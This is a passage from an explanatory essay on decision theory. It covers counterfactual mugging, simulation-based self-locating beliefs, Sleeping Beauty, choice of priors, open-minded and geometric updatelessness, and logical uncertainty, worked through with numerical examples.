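Indexical values also undermine a premise of the argument from consistency, that the agent has the same goals before and after the toss. Before the toss, the agent might see either result, so it wants money for itself in both branches and favours a policy of paying. After tails, "I" refers only to the person who saw tails, and that person gains nothing from a prize on heads. The agent would still describe its goal as "money for me", but that goal no longer includes money on heads. An agent that weights money in each branch by that branch's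 prior probability keeps the same goal throughout and pays after tails.

An agent could also care about the other branch, but less than about its own. Let w be the value, after tails, of a dollar on heads compared with a dollar in hand. If the coin is fair and Omega is never wrong, the agent should pay C for a prize of B when

w × B > C

Suppose Omega still asks for $100 but would have paid only $101 on heads. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of ½ × $101 − ½ × $100 = 50 cents, so an agent that values both branches equally still pays. But if the agent values a dollar on heads at only 99 cents, the prize is worth $99.99 to it, and it refuses.

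| Value of a dollar on heads | Prize of $10,000 | Prize of $101 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Worth $10,000: pay | Worth $101: pay |
| 99 cents | Worth $9,900: pay | Worth $99.99: refuse |
| 50 cents | Worth $5,000: pay | Worth $50.50: refuse |
| Half a cent | Worth $50: refuse | Worth about 51 cents: refuse |
| Nothing | Worth $0: refuse | Worth $0: refuse |

An agent can therefore pay in Nesov's game and refuse in the $101 game without being inconsistent. If Omega is right with probability p, the condition becomes w × (2p − 1) × B > C. When w is 1, the accuracy threshold is the same as before.

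We can't tell from an agent's choices alone whether it gives heads zero probability or doesn't care what happens on heads. Expected utility multiplies probability by value, so the term for heads is zero either way. We can therefore describe updating as ceasing to care about the branches we have ruled out. On this description, an agent who pays Omega and one who refuses can agree on all the facts and calculate correctly, but care about different things.

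But indexical values can't fully explain why someone would refuse to pay Omega. In Bomb, the predictor's simulation may be a second person whom the agent could care about. In counterfactual mugging, nobody receives the $10,000, so even an unselfish agent can raise the certainty objection. Suppose that after tails Omega asks the agent to let one stranger die, and that on heads it would have saved a hundred strangers if it had predicted that the agent would agree to this. Someone who cares equally about everyone who actually exists still refuses, because refusing saves a stranger and harms nobody. The disagreement is therefore about whether unrealised outcomes can matter to an agent, which depends on more than how selfish it is.

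If such outcomes can matter, an agent that pays Omega need not violate Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that values every branch by its prior probability assigns a utility of $4,950 to paying and zero to refusing, so paying has the higher utility. To call this agent irrational, a critic would have to show that its values are mistaken, and can't do so by appealing to Guaranteed Payoffs. Likewise, defenders who think everyone should pay would have to show that it is a mistake to care only about what actually happens. They can't do so by appealing to UDT, because UDT assumes that the other branches count.

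## Whether the agent can know which branch it is in

Both sides have so far accepted that an agent facing Omega's request knows how the coin landed, but some authors deny this. They argue that if Omega works by simulation, an agent that hears "tails" may be the simulation, in a world where the coin landed heads. Its choice could then still affect whether Omega pays out the $10,000, so even an agent following CDT has a reason to pay. A defender of FDT used the same argument about Bomb.

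### Being inside the prediction

The idea comes from discussions of Newcomb's problem. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), Aaronson asks how a predictor could be so reliable. Someone might choose how many boxes to take by counting the letters in the name of a childhood summer camp counsellor. To foresee that choice, a predictor must know about the counsellor and anything else the person might bring into the decision. Aaronson concludes that the predictor has to run a copy of the person, so detailed that the person can't tell which of the two they are, even by pinching themselves, because the copy does the same.

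Neal (2006) makes the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He had first written it twenty years earlier, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. He assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, which implies that an accurate enough simulation of a person is conscious.

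If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Cooper and colleagues calculate the expected gain from taking one box for an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one gains $1,000,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second, so a CDT agent with these beliefs takes one box, for an expected gain of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

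Nozick supported taking both boxes by imagining a friend who can see inside them and would surely advise taking both. Neal replies that if the agent is a simulation, the friend may not be there, and that a friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box.

In counterfactual mugging, Omega needs a prediction only if the coin lands heads. Suppose that it then runs one simulation, in which the agent hears that the coin landed tails and that Omega wants $100. Whichever way the coin lands, one agent hears the request: the real one after tails, or the simulated one after heads. An agent that hears it therefore gives each possibility a credence of ½. The simulation's $100 isn't real money, so paying is worth

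½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

This is also the policy's value under the prior, but the agent gives no weight to any branch it has ruled out. It has updated on everything it observed. Hearing "tails" didn't tell it how the coin landed, so MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply.

Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest, yet the simulated agent hears something false. If Omega never deceived even its simulations, an agent that heard "tails" could be sure that it was real. But Omega would then be simulating someone who hears something different from what the real agent hears, and the two might choose differently. Similarly, according to a discussion of Newcomb's problem on the website Constructor Theory, neither an agent nor its perfect simulation can tell which one it is, because they would then know different things and the simulation wouldn't be perfect. Omega's honesty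 must therefore be limited to what it tells real people.

### What the simulation has to want

A simulated agent never gets to spend the $10,000. Neal therefore supposes that it has sympathy for the real agent, or that the agent meant to give the money to charity. Aaronson says in a comment under his post that the agent's goal, by assumption, is to maximise the real agent's earnings.

The argument fails without some such assumption. An agent with purely indexical values refuses to pay, because paying has an expected value of ½ × $0 − ½ × $100 = −$50.

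The assumption can be quite weak, though. The simulated agent only has to value a dollar in the real agent's hands at just over one cent. It also doesn't have to care about unrealised outcomes, as an agent that pays while certain of tails must, because the coin really landed heads and its payment gets $10,000 for a person who exists.

### Sleeping Beauty

The credence of ½ was easy to defend because only one agent hears the request on either result. If Omega runs a different number of simulations, the agent needs a rule for self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is. The Sleeping Beauty problem is the standard test case for such rules.

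Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget Monday. She knows the whole procedure, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. What probability should she then assign to the coin having landed heads?

David Lewis answered ½, because Beauty was certain to wake at least once and has learned nothing new. Adam Elga answered ⅓, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Philosophers call these answers halving and thirding. Conitzer reports in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that the dispute is unsettled. One way to test the answers is to give Beauty a decision to make.

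Neal offers Sleeping Beauty a bet at every awakening, which wins her $2 if the coin landed tails and loses her $3 if it landed heads. By the prior, accepting every time is worth ½ × $4 − ½ × $3 = 50 cents. A CDT agent considers only the current bet. If it is a halver, it values that bet at ½ × $2 − ½ × $3 = −50 cents and refuses. If it is a thirder, it values the bet at ⅔ × $2 − ⅓ × $3 = 33 cents and accepts.

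A halver who follows EDT also accepts. Her accepting now is evidence that she accepts on the other day too if the coin landed tails, so she counts both wins and calculates the same expected value of 50 cents as she would from the prior. Thirding therefore suits CDT, and halving suits EDT. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies both combinations as alternatives to ex ante optimality.

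The same thing happens if Omega runs its simulation whichever way the coin lands. An agent that hears the request could then be in any of three positions:

| Position | Credence by halving | Credence by thirding | What paying brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, after heads | ½ | ⅓ | The prize |
| Simulated, after tails | ¼ | ⅓ | Nothing |
| Real, after tails | ¼ | ⅓ | −$100 |

With a prize of $10,000, a CDT agent pays under either rule, since paying is worth $4,975 by halving and $3,300 by thirding. With a prize of only $60, paying loses $20 on average by the prior. An agent that uses thirding values paying at −$13.33 and refuses, while one that uses halving values it at ½ × $60 − ¼ × $100 = $5 and pays.

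Thirding gets the sign right because it divides the value calculated from the prior by the expected number of times that an agent hears the request. That number is 1.5 here, so thirding gives −$20 / 1.5 = −$13.33. When Omega simulated the agent only after heads, the expected number was 1, so thirding gave the same $4,950 as the prior.

### Which policies CDT permits

Cooper and colleagues ask whether suitable self-locating beliefs can reconcile CDT with the ex ante optimal policy in general. In their model, the agent chooses a policy, which may be random, such as paying 80% of the time. Each dependant's behaviour is a function of that policy. The world then passes through a series of states, with one dependant acting in each, until it reaches an outcome.

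In the simplest problems every dependant is an exact copy of the agent. Generalised thirding then makes the agent's credence in being at state s proportional to how often s is expected to occur:

P(s | π) = E[number of times s occurs | π] / E[number of times any choice occurs | π]

A CDT agent evaluates an act by asking what would happen if it took that act now and followed its policy π everywhere else. CDT permits π if an agent that expects to follow π has no act it would rather take.

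The authors use this to model a Newcomb predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin of its own. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer then finds the million with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. The agent's credence in being the simulation is ¼ by halving and ⅓ by thirding. With a credence of ⅓, taking one box is better by ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667.

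We can model a fallible Omega that is right with probability p in the same way. After heads, it simulates the agent with probability 2p − 1 and otherwise decides by tossing another coin. Under thirding, the agent's credence in being the simulation is then (2p − 1) / 2p. At 50.5% accuracy this is 1/101, and the expected value of paying is 1/101 × $10,000 − 100/101 × $100 = $0. So CDT with thirding gives the same accuracy threshold as calculating expected value from the prior.

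This agreement follows from a theorem. When every dependant is an exact copy, CDT with generalised thirding permits a policy if and only if no small shift of probability towards any act would raise the policy's expected utility by the prior. In symbols, for every act a,

∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0

CDT always permits an ex ante optimal policy, because no change can improve it. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved this in 1997. But CDT also permits policies that only a large change could improve, and some that are even worse.

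Cooper and colleagues give an example with twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and helps Dorothea only if she cooperates both times. Her help is worth 3 to Dorothea, while cooperating costs Dorothea 2. Each time she chooses, Theodora behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and then copied the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives a credence of 6/7 to being a simulation. CDT then permits three policies:

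| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best of Dorothea's policies, and the middle one is the worst. If she expects to follow the worst, cooperating and defecting look equally good to her, so CDT gives her no reason to change.

Some kinds of dependence can't come from any finite number of simulations. In another version of the twins' problem, the chance that Theodora cooperates involves a square root, but finitely many simulations can produce only polynomials. One proposal for such cases, "generalised generalised thirding", doesn't need simulations. It gives each dependant a weight that reflects how strongly its behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The agent's credence in being that dependant is proportional to this weight times the number of times the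 dependant is expected to act. In the square-root version, Dorothea can give a credence of 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being Theodora. She then prefers to cooperate, which is also the best policy according to the prior. The theorem holds for these beliefs too, provided that the dependence changes smoothly.

### A losing bet with two simulations

Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails and would have paid only $100 on heads. Under the prior, paying loses 50 cents on average, so the agent should refuse. But suppose Omega also runs two simulations after heads and none after tails.

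Thirding gives the agent a credence of ⅔ in being one of the simulations. If it assumes that paying in a simulation would secure the whole $100, paying seems to be worth ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33. An agent that reasoned this way would lose money on average, and Omega could make the bet look even better by running more simulations.

The mistake is to credit each simulation with the full $100, although Omega pays it only once. The correct credit depends on how Omega uses the two answers. If it consults one simulation at random, each has a 50% chance of affecting the payment. Paying is then worth ⅔ × ½ × $100 − ⅓ × $101, or about −33 cents, so a CDT agent correctly refuses.

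If Omega pays only when both simulations pay, what the agent should do depends on what it expects to do. An agent that expects to pay assumes the other simulation will pay too, so its own payment is decisive and worth $33. An agent that expects to refuse thinks paying would achieve nothing if it is a simulation and would lose $101 if it is real. Each expectation therefore justifies acting on it, so CDT permits the right policy but doesn't require it. CDT even permits paying with probability 0.505, which is the worst policy available and loses $12.75 on average.

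The forum post *SUDT* discusses a case that it credits to a user called Psy-Kosh, with much higher stakes and no simulations. Omega tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads it asks each of a million people how the coin landed, and on tails it asks only one of them, chosen at random. It destroys the world unless everyone it asks answers correctly. If everyone's policy is to say "tails", the world survives 99.9% of the time.

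Anyone Omega asks should still be almost sure that the coin landed heads, at odds of about 1,000 to 1, because her chance of being asked was one in a million if it landed tails. If she expects the others to say "heads", she should say it too. If she expects them to say "tails", she should also say "tails", because a lone "heads" can't save the world if the coin landed heads and would destroy it if the coin landed tails. Each policy is again best for someone who expects the others to follow it, even though the policy of saying "tails" destroys the world 99.9% of the time.

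### Where no self-locating beliefs help

Cooper and colleagues also prove that their approach has limits. In one case, a predictor leaves the agent a bottle of wine, after poisoning it if the agent would drink with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poison −100, and leaving the bottle alone 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

But an agent that expects never to drink also expects the wine to be good. If it is the real agent, drinking is worth 1. If it is part of the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. So it would rather drink, and CDT doesn't permit the best policy.

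Other self-locating beliefs would not help if they meet two conditions. The agent must give some credence to being an existing exact copy of itself, and think that its choice affects what that copy does. It must also give no credence to situations that never arise under its policy. The problem arises because the predictor raises the chance of poison from 0 to 1 as soon as there is any chance that the agent will drink. If the predictor instead ran one simulation and poisoned the wine only if the simulation drank, the best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, and CDT with thirding would permit it.

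The agent and its simulations also need to be able to randomise independently. Suppose that in the $101 bet Omega pays if *either* simulation pays. If they can randomise independently, the best policy is to pay 49.5% of the time, which is worth $12.25 and is the only policy CDT permits. If the agent can't randomise at all, the best policy is to refuse, but CDT permits neither refusing nor paying, because an agent that expects to refuse thinks it could secure the $100 by paying, and an agent that expects to pay thinks the other simulation will secure it anyway.

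### If Omega simulates nobody

A commenter under Aaronson's post doubted that predicting a choice between boxes requires a copy of the whole person, since a copy of a small part of the brain might be enough. Aaronson replied that people can base the choice on any memory or feeling they like, which is true, but few people do. The commenter later pointed out that if the argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether someone knew and accepted it.

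Neal thinks that anyone who wants us to take Newcomb's problem seriously as a paradox should at least hint at how a predictor could be so accurate without a simulation. This is reasonable if the predictor is almost never wrong, but in counterfactual mugging Omega can be much less accurate. An Omega that was right 60% of the time might rely on a questionnaire, and a policy of paying would still be worth $950 more than refusing.

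Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if nobody runs a simulation. They reason that whether something counts as the agent might depend only on its behaviour, which an accurate prediction matches. They also let an agent give credence to being something that makes different observations. Otherwise twins with differently coloured shoes could tell themselves apart, and CDT would again recommend that they defect.

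If Omega predicts perfectly but simulates nobody, their weights can give the agent a credence of ½ in being Omega's prediction, and paying is again worth $4,950. But the weights aren't unique. We can double the prediction's weight if we also halve the effect that the agent's choice has on it. The credence then rises to ⅔, and paying is worth ⅔ × ½ × $10,000 − ⅓ × $100 = $3,300. The agent pays either way, but a credence that varies with the choice of weights is hard to understand as a belief about where the agent is, because that question should have one answer.

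*SUDT* proposes that an agent consider whether it is an "l-zombie", a version of itself that nobody ever runs. What such a version would choose can still affect what Omega does, so the agent should pay in case it is one. But a version that nobody runs has no experiences, so an agent that is actually listening to Omega can conclude that it isn't an l-zombie.

The card game between Alice and Bob raises the same difficulty without exotic technology. Few people in Alice's position would seriously wonder whether they existed only in Bob's imagination. If Alice doesn't wonder this, she knows that her card is low, and under CDT she should show it, even when always hiding her card is the better policy.

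## Which earlier beliefs should judge the policy

We can't say which policy is best until someone specifies a prior. In Nesov's story, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it never knew about Omega's offer while still waiting for the toss. Anyone who tells the agent to pay has to construct the beliefs of an agent in that position. There are several ways to do so, even though the coin's fairness makes the choice of prior seem obvious.

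### Four starting points

We could judge the policy by what the agent would have believed just before the toss if it had known the rules, or by the credences it had at the start of its life. Meacham considers the second option in a footnote and finds it arbitrary, because he sees no obvious reason to favour an agent's first credences over its last ones. He is more attracted to using "ur-priors", the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. He credits a related suggestion to Dennis Whitcomb, which is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

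Barnett instead dates the policy from the earliest physical system that implements the agent's decision procedure. The agent uses its present credences, except that it ignores what it has observed about events between that point and its act.

These starting points usually lead to the same act, because even a policy judged by very old beliefs can make the act depend on what the agent has learned since. The choice between them matters when the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, or when the old beliefs were unreasonable.

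Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes an agent whose maker wants flowers. She reads its code and switches it on only if she predicts it will plant some. Suppose existing is worth 10 to the agent, never existing is worth 0, and planting costs 1. By its ur-priors, a policy of planting is worth 9 and a policy of refusing is worth 0, so it plants. Its first credences after she switches it on already include the fact that it exists, and by those credences refusing is worth 10. Barnett's agent plants, because its code existed before anyone switched it on.

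### The psychologist who keeps tossing

Barnett's swindler, who tosses a coin until it lands tails and only then asks for money, shows how easily the candidates can disagree. Suppose that a psychologist asks for $100 on tails. If he is honest, he tosses once and would have paid $300 on heads to anyone who would pay on tails, so a policy of paying is worth ½ × $300 − ½ × $100 = $100. If he is a swindler, the same policy loses $100. Where s is the probability that he is a swindler, paying is worth

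(1 − s) × $100 − s × $100 = $(100 − 200s)

and the agent should pay only if s is below ½.

The agent has no evidence about him before he speaks. As a child, it trusted nearly everyone and would have put s at 10%. It has since become more suspicious, only by thinking about why strangers offer people money, and just before the toss it would have put s at 40%. We assume an ideally reasonable subject would put it at 60%.

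| Beliefs that judge the policy | Probability of a swindler | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's first credences | 10% | +$80 |
| Its credences just before the toss | 40% | +$20 |
| An ideal subject's initial credences | 60% | −$20 |
| Its credences after the request, with the coin reset to even odds | 57% | −$14 |

The figure of 57% comes from a partial update. A swindler always asks for money, while an honest psychologist asks only half the time, so the request raises the agent's suspicion from 40% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × ½), or about 57%. If the agent then gives heads an even chance again but keeps its new suspicion, it has used the tails result to judge the psychologist but ignored it when estimating the chance of heads. An agent that ignores the toss must also ignore everything it inferred from it. Barnett's rule has this effect because the request, like the toss, comes after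 the policy.

But his rule has an odd consequence too, because it covers only events that happen after the policy exists. The agent pays if the psychologist tossed an hour after someone wrote its code, but if he finished tossing before then, the agent seems free to treat tails as fixed, and it refuses. The offer is equally good in both cases by the agent's ur-priors, and an honest psychologist would have paid out on heads either way.

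Meacham also has a version for agents that can't tell what their initial credences were. It weights each possible set of initial credences by the probability the agent now gives it. If our agent is 75% sure that it started at 10% and 25% sure that it started at 60%, paying is worth 0.75 × $80 − 0.25 × $20 = $55.

Meacham argues that anyone who objects that acting on current credences is more reasonable than deferring to any of these earlier ones is assuming that ordinary expected utility theory is correct. In his view, we are justified in accepting a cohesive theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. Barnett doesn't think this gives us enough reason to use ur-priors. Following Greene, he argues that in cases like Newcomb's problem we imagine choosing from an earlier time, not with less evidence.

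### No-mega

Suppose a second being, No-mega, is as honest as Omega and predicts just as well. No-mega asks for nothing, and gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have refused to pay Omega after tails.

A box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. If Omega comes out, it tosses a fair coin and plays Nesov's game. Before the agent opens the box, its two policies are worth:

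V(pay Omega) = (1 − p) × $4,950

V(refuse Omega) = p × $10,000

Paying is the better policy when 4,950 is greater than 14,950p, so when p is below about 0.33.

| Probability of No-mega | Value of paying Omega | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $4,455 | $1,000 |
| 0.33 | $3,316.50 | $3,300 |
| 0.5 | $2,475 | $5,000 |

Even an agent that will probably meet neither Omega nor No-mega should pay if it thinks Omega is at least about 2.02 times as likely to appear as No-mega. If No-mega offers $1,000,000 instead, Omega has to be about 202 times as likely.

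Now suppose that p is ½ and Omega steps out of the box. An updateless agent may not simply lower p to zero on seeing Omega, because that would be updating on who came out of the box. The box could have contained No-mega, just as the coin could have landed heads. An agent that ignores how the coin landed but takes into account who made the offer will value paying at $4,950 and pay for any initial value of p. With p at ½, it gets $2,475 on average instead of $5,000.

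The agent should pay if we judge by the beliefs it could have had when it knew Omega was in the box but the coin had not been tossed, and refuse if we judge by its beliefs before it opened the box. This is a problem for the argument from consistency, on which the agent should pay because it would have wanted to before the toss. By the same reasoning, it should refuse because it would have wanted to before opening the box. A defender of paying has to explain why we should use the agent's beliefs from just before the toss rather than any earlier ones.

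Nesov's story does not rule out No-mega, though it mentions neither No-mega nor a box. Nesov says that nothing else will happen differently as a result of the agent's choice, but this condition covers only what follows from the choice in the branch where Omega asks for money. No-mega's $10,000 is in another branch, and so is the $10,000 on heads. To get the usual answer, we also have to assume that the agent's prior gives rival predictors little weight.

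Another reply is that an agent with no information about such beings should expect them to cancel out, because for each one that rewards refusing, another might reward paying. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) raises a general version of the problem, in which lizards in another possible world reward agents for updating. A commenter said that these lizards would matter only if they outnumbered lizards with the opposite preference. Demski agreed that he had overstated the danger, but thought it improbable that everything would cancel. He still expects an agent with a broad prior to face many situations where such possibilities influence its actions more than its knowledge of its own branch does.

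Agents that update can have strange priors too. Another commenter imagined someone who never eats apples because he thinks a God who otherwise never intervenes will reward him for it after death. Demski accepts the comparison but thinks the problem is worse for UDT. An updating agent that discovers it isn't in the lizards' world can stop caring what they want, while a UDT agent keeps giving that world its original weight.

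### Possibilities nobody had thought of

Most people who meet Omega will never have assigned any probability to doing so. Updating can't help, since it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent has already considered. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it realises that its prior left something out. Their main concern is that an early AI system might rush to commit to a policy before it has thought of everything relevant.

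Their example is a game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver race towards each other and each can either swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. The other driver moves first, but he predicts Alice perfectly. If she would dare even after seeing him dare, he swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares and she gets −1. If both dare, they crash, which is worth −10 to her. Her best policy against this driver is to dare no matter what he does.

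Some drivers, however, are crazy and dare whatever Alice's policy is:

| Alice's policy if he dares | Normal driver | Crazy driver | Value if 5% are crazy | Value if 50% are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy if the probability of a crazy driver is above 10%. But Alice has never thought of crazy drivers, so she settles on daring. Then the other driver dares, which she had thought impossible, and she realises that he might be crazy.

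A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan. Macé and colleagues reject this because the plan came from a prior with an important gap. The plan may also be impossible to follow, for instance if the agent discovers that the rules forbid the act it had planned. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had thought of everything it can think of now, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. If Alice decides that she should have thought the two kinds of driver equally likely, she swerves.

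Alice still hasn't updated on seeing the other driver dare. If she had, she would swerve whatever her prior was, because she would lose 1 by swerving and 10 by daring. If she is open-minded and decides that she should have put the probability of a crazy driver at 5%, she keeps daring. A normal driver would have predicted this and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy, and she is certain to crash. Open-mindedness therefore changes which priors lead to the crash, but it doesn't answer the objection from Bomb.

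Other people can also exploit an agent's open mind. A normal driver might know that daring will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1, although a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider a compromise in which the agent revises its policy only if nobody can exploit the revision. In this game, the compromise requires Alice to keep daring, which is worth −5 by her new prior if half of all drivers are crazy. They prefer to accept the exploitation and take the −1. This seems better, because Alice can't consistently believe in crazy drivers and choose a policy as though they didn't exist.

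An open-minded agent that meets Omega for the first time can now do the calculation Nesov intended. It decides how probable Omega's game should have been, gives the coin even odds and compares the two policies. But a bystander who wants the agent to keep its $100 only has to describe a generous enough No-mega, and the agent then has to decide how probable No-mega should have been as well.

### How to fill the gap in a prior

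Macé and colleagues don't say which new prior to adopt. They mention splitting the probability evenly but call the example unrealistic, and suggest that Alice might instead consider the evolutionary processes that could have produced her opponent. Another popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, requires the agent to preserve the ratios between the probabilities of its old possibilities. An agent that thought A twice as likely as B should still think so after thinking of C. The rule doesn't limit the probability of C, and it doesn't constrain Alice at all because she had considered only one kind of driver. Other philosophers reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule because thinking of C can be evidence about A and B.

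Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that ordinary Bayesianism can handle new possibilities. On her view, an agent that becomes aware of something refines the possibilities it already had. Suppose Alice had originally kept 5% for "something I haven't thought of". If crazy drivers are a refinement of that possibility, their probability is at most 5% and she should keep daring, whereas under the even split she should swerve.

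The theory of learning that gave open-minded updatelessness its name also has a problem. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the original version loses the classical guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis. They offer a version that keeps a form of this guarantee. Their result concerns statistical prediction, not policies, but it suggests that adding hypotheses along the way is not as harmless as it looks.

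Under *Open-minded updatelessness*, a commenter pointed out that an agent can't expect its future updates to move its beliefs in any particular direction, since its prior should already reflect them. That is a good reason for Alice not to plan on becoming more afraid of crazy drivers. But it doesn't settle which prior she should use once she has thought of such drivers. The defenders answer that she should use the one she ought to have had.

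### Updateless agents that learn

Demski thinks an updateless agent should sometimes change its prior even if it hasn't thought of anything new. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* begins with an agent that pays Omega after tails. A week later Omega returns, says it is using the same toss, and asks for another $100. By the prior, the second offer is as good as the first. If Omega came back every week for 50 years, the agent would hand over $260,000 over a coin it had known all along was tails. Several commenters were willing to accept this, since by the prior the policy of making those 2,600 payments is worth $12.87 million. One of them saw no real difference between this and a single request for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example convinces mainly people who already agree with him.

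His discussion of "nosy neighbours" in the comments is more persuasive. An agent is unsure whether rainbows or puppies are what matters, gives each hypothesis a probability of ½, and will find out before it acts. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter, because puppies are harder to make. A UDT agent will normally wait for the evidence and make whichever matters. Now suppose the hypotheses are nosy neighbours, meaning that under each one, what the agent would have made if the other were true also counts at full value.

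| Policy | Value if each hypothesis counts only its own world | Value if each counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make what turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what turns out not to matter | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, the best policy is to make rainbows even after discovering that only puppies matter. Demski argues that a broad prior is likely to contain hypotheses like these and that we can't easily remove them all in advance.

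One commenter thought such problems were more about philosophy than learning, because we still have to work out what our priors should be. Demski accepted that the two are closely related. Macé and colleagues' approach also allows for philosophical reflection, since an agent may revise its prior after finding a better principle for choosing one.

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns his position into a definite rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the agent updates and acts in the ordinary way. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that fallback:

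maximise Πₕ [Uₕ(π) − Uₕ(fallback)]

where Uₕ(π) is the value of policy π by hypothesis h. No party accepts less than the fallback. In the example with nosy neighbours, updating gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Always making rainbows would raise the first to 200 and reduce the second to 0, so the puppy hypothesis refuses. The agent therefore makes whatever turns out to matter.

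Whether this agent pays Omega depends on how it divides its prior. If one hypothesis covers both results of the fair coin, a policy of paying gains $4,950 under that hypothesis, and the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis and brings nothing in return, so the agent refuses. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, paying on both results gains $9,900 under each hypothesis, so the agent pays even if the hypotheses are separate. It also pays in the unequal version, where the gains are $9,900 and $1,000. Treating heads and tails as separate hypotheses thus supports the position that the unequal game suggested, which is to follow the policy where it benefits the agent in every branch but still refuse Omega.

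A comment under *Geometric UDT* points out that the rule has trouble with hypotheses that have opposite values. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so no policy can make the product positive, even one that helps every other hypothesis and leaves these two no better or worse off. Demski believes that everything he writes in *Geometric UDT* about uncertain values also applies to uncertainty about the correct prior. If so, the agent needs a further prior to weight the candidate priors.

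LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, describes the aim of this work as allowing some changes in probabilities "without fully updating on evidence". Nobody has yet given a generally accepted account of which changes to allow.

### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

Nesov also proposed a version of his game without a coin. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks the agent for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would pay the $100 when the digit is even.

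A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd. An ideal reasoner, who knows every consequence of its assumptions, gives an odd digit a probability of zero before it observes anything. By its prior, a policy of paying is worth

0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100

so the ex ante optimal policy is to refuse. For this reasoner, there is no earlier state of ignorance to return to.

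Someone who hasn't calculated the digit is in a different position. Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* uses the example of the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). It seems right to give an odd digit a probability of ½, although the rules of arithmetic already determine whether the digit is odd. Logical uncertainty is this uncertainty about mathematical claims one hasn't worked out. With a probability of ½ for each parity, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, the same as with a coin.

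These probabilities are hard to make precise. One of the two claims about the digit is false, and an agent that worked out all of the false claim's consequences could derive any statement, as with the impossible outputs in FDT. Ordinary probability theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent already knows what every hypothesis implies, which no real agent does.

It is also less clear what Omega is predicting. If Omega runs a copy of the agent and lets the copy calculate the digit, the agent can collect the prize without ever being willing to pay when Omega asks. It can do this by adopting the rule "pay only if the digit is odd". If the digit is odd, the copy pays and Omega rewards the agent. If it is even, Omega asks for $100 and the agent refuses.

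To prevent this, Nesov's Omega finds where the copy uses the result of the calculation and replaces "odd" with "even". The copy then refuses, and the agent gets nothing. But it may not be obvious where to make the change in a more complicated mind, or what to change if the question is whether 0 is even. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the game isn't well defined if the agent checks the digit itself. When the digit is odd, there is no fact about what the agent would do after correctly verifying that it is even. Omega could lie to an agent that doesn't check, or the agent's checking procedure could malfunction, but the agent would then be responding to an error, not to an even digit.

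The difficulty disappears if Omega chooses at random *which* digit to use. An ideal reasoner that knows every digit of pi still doesn't know which one Omega will pick, so it can treat the digit's parity like a coin toss. This makes the game equivalent to the original, in which the unrealised outcome was possible.

### A weak mind that writes a strong one

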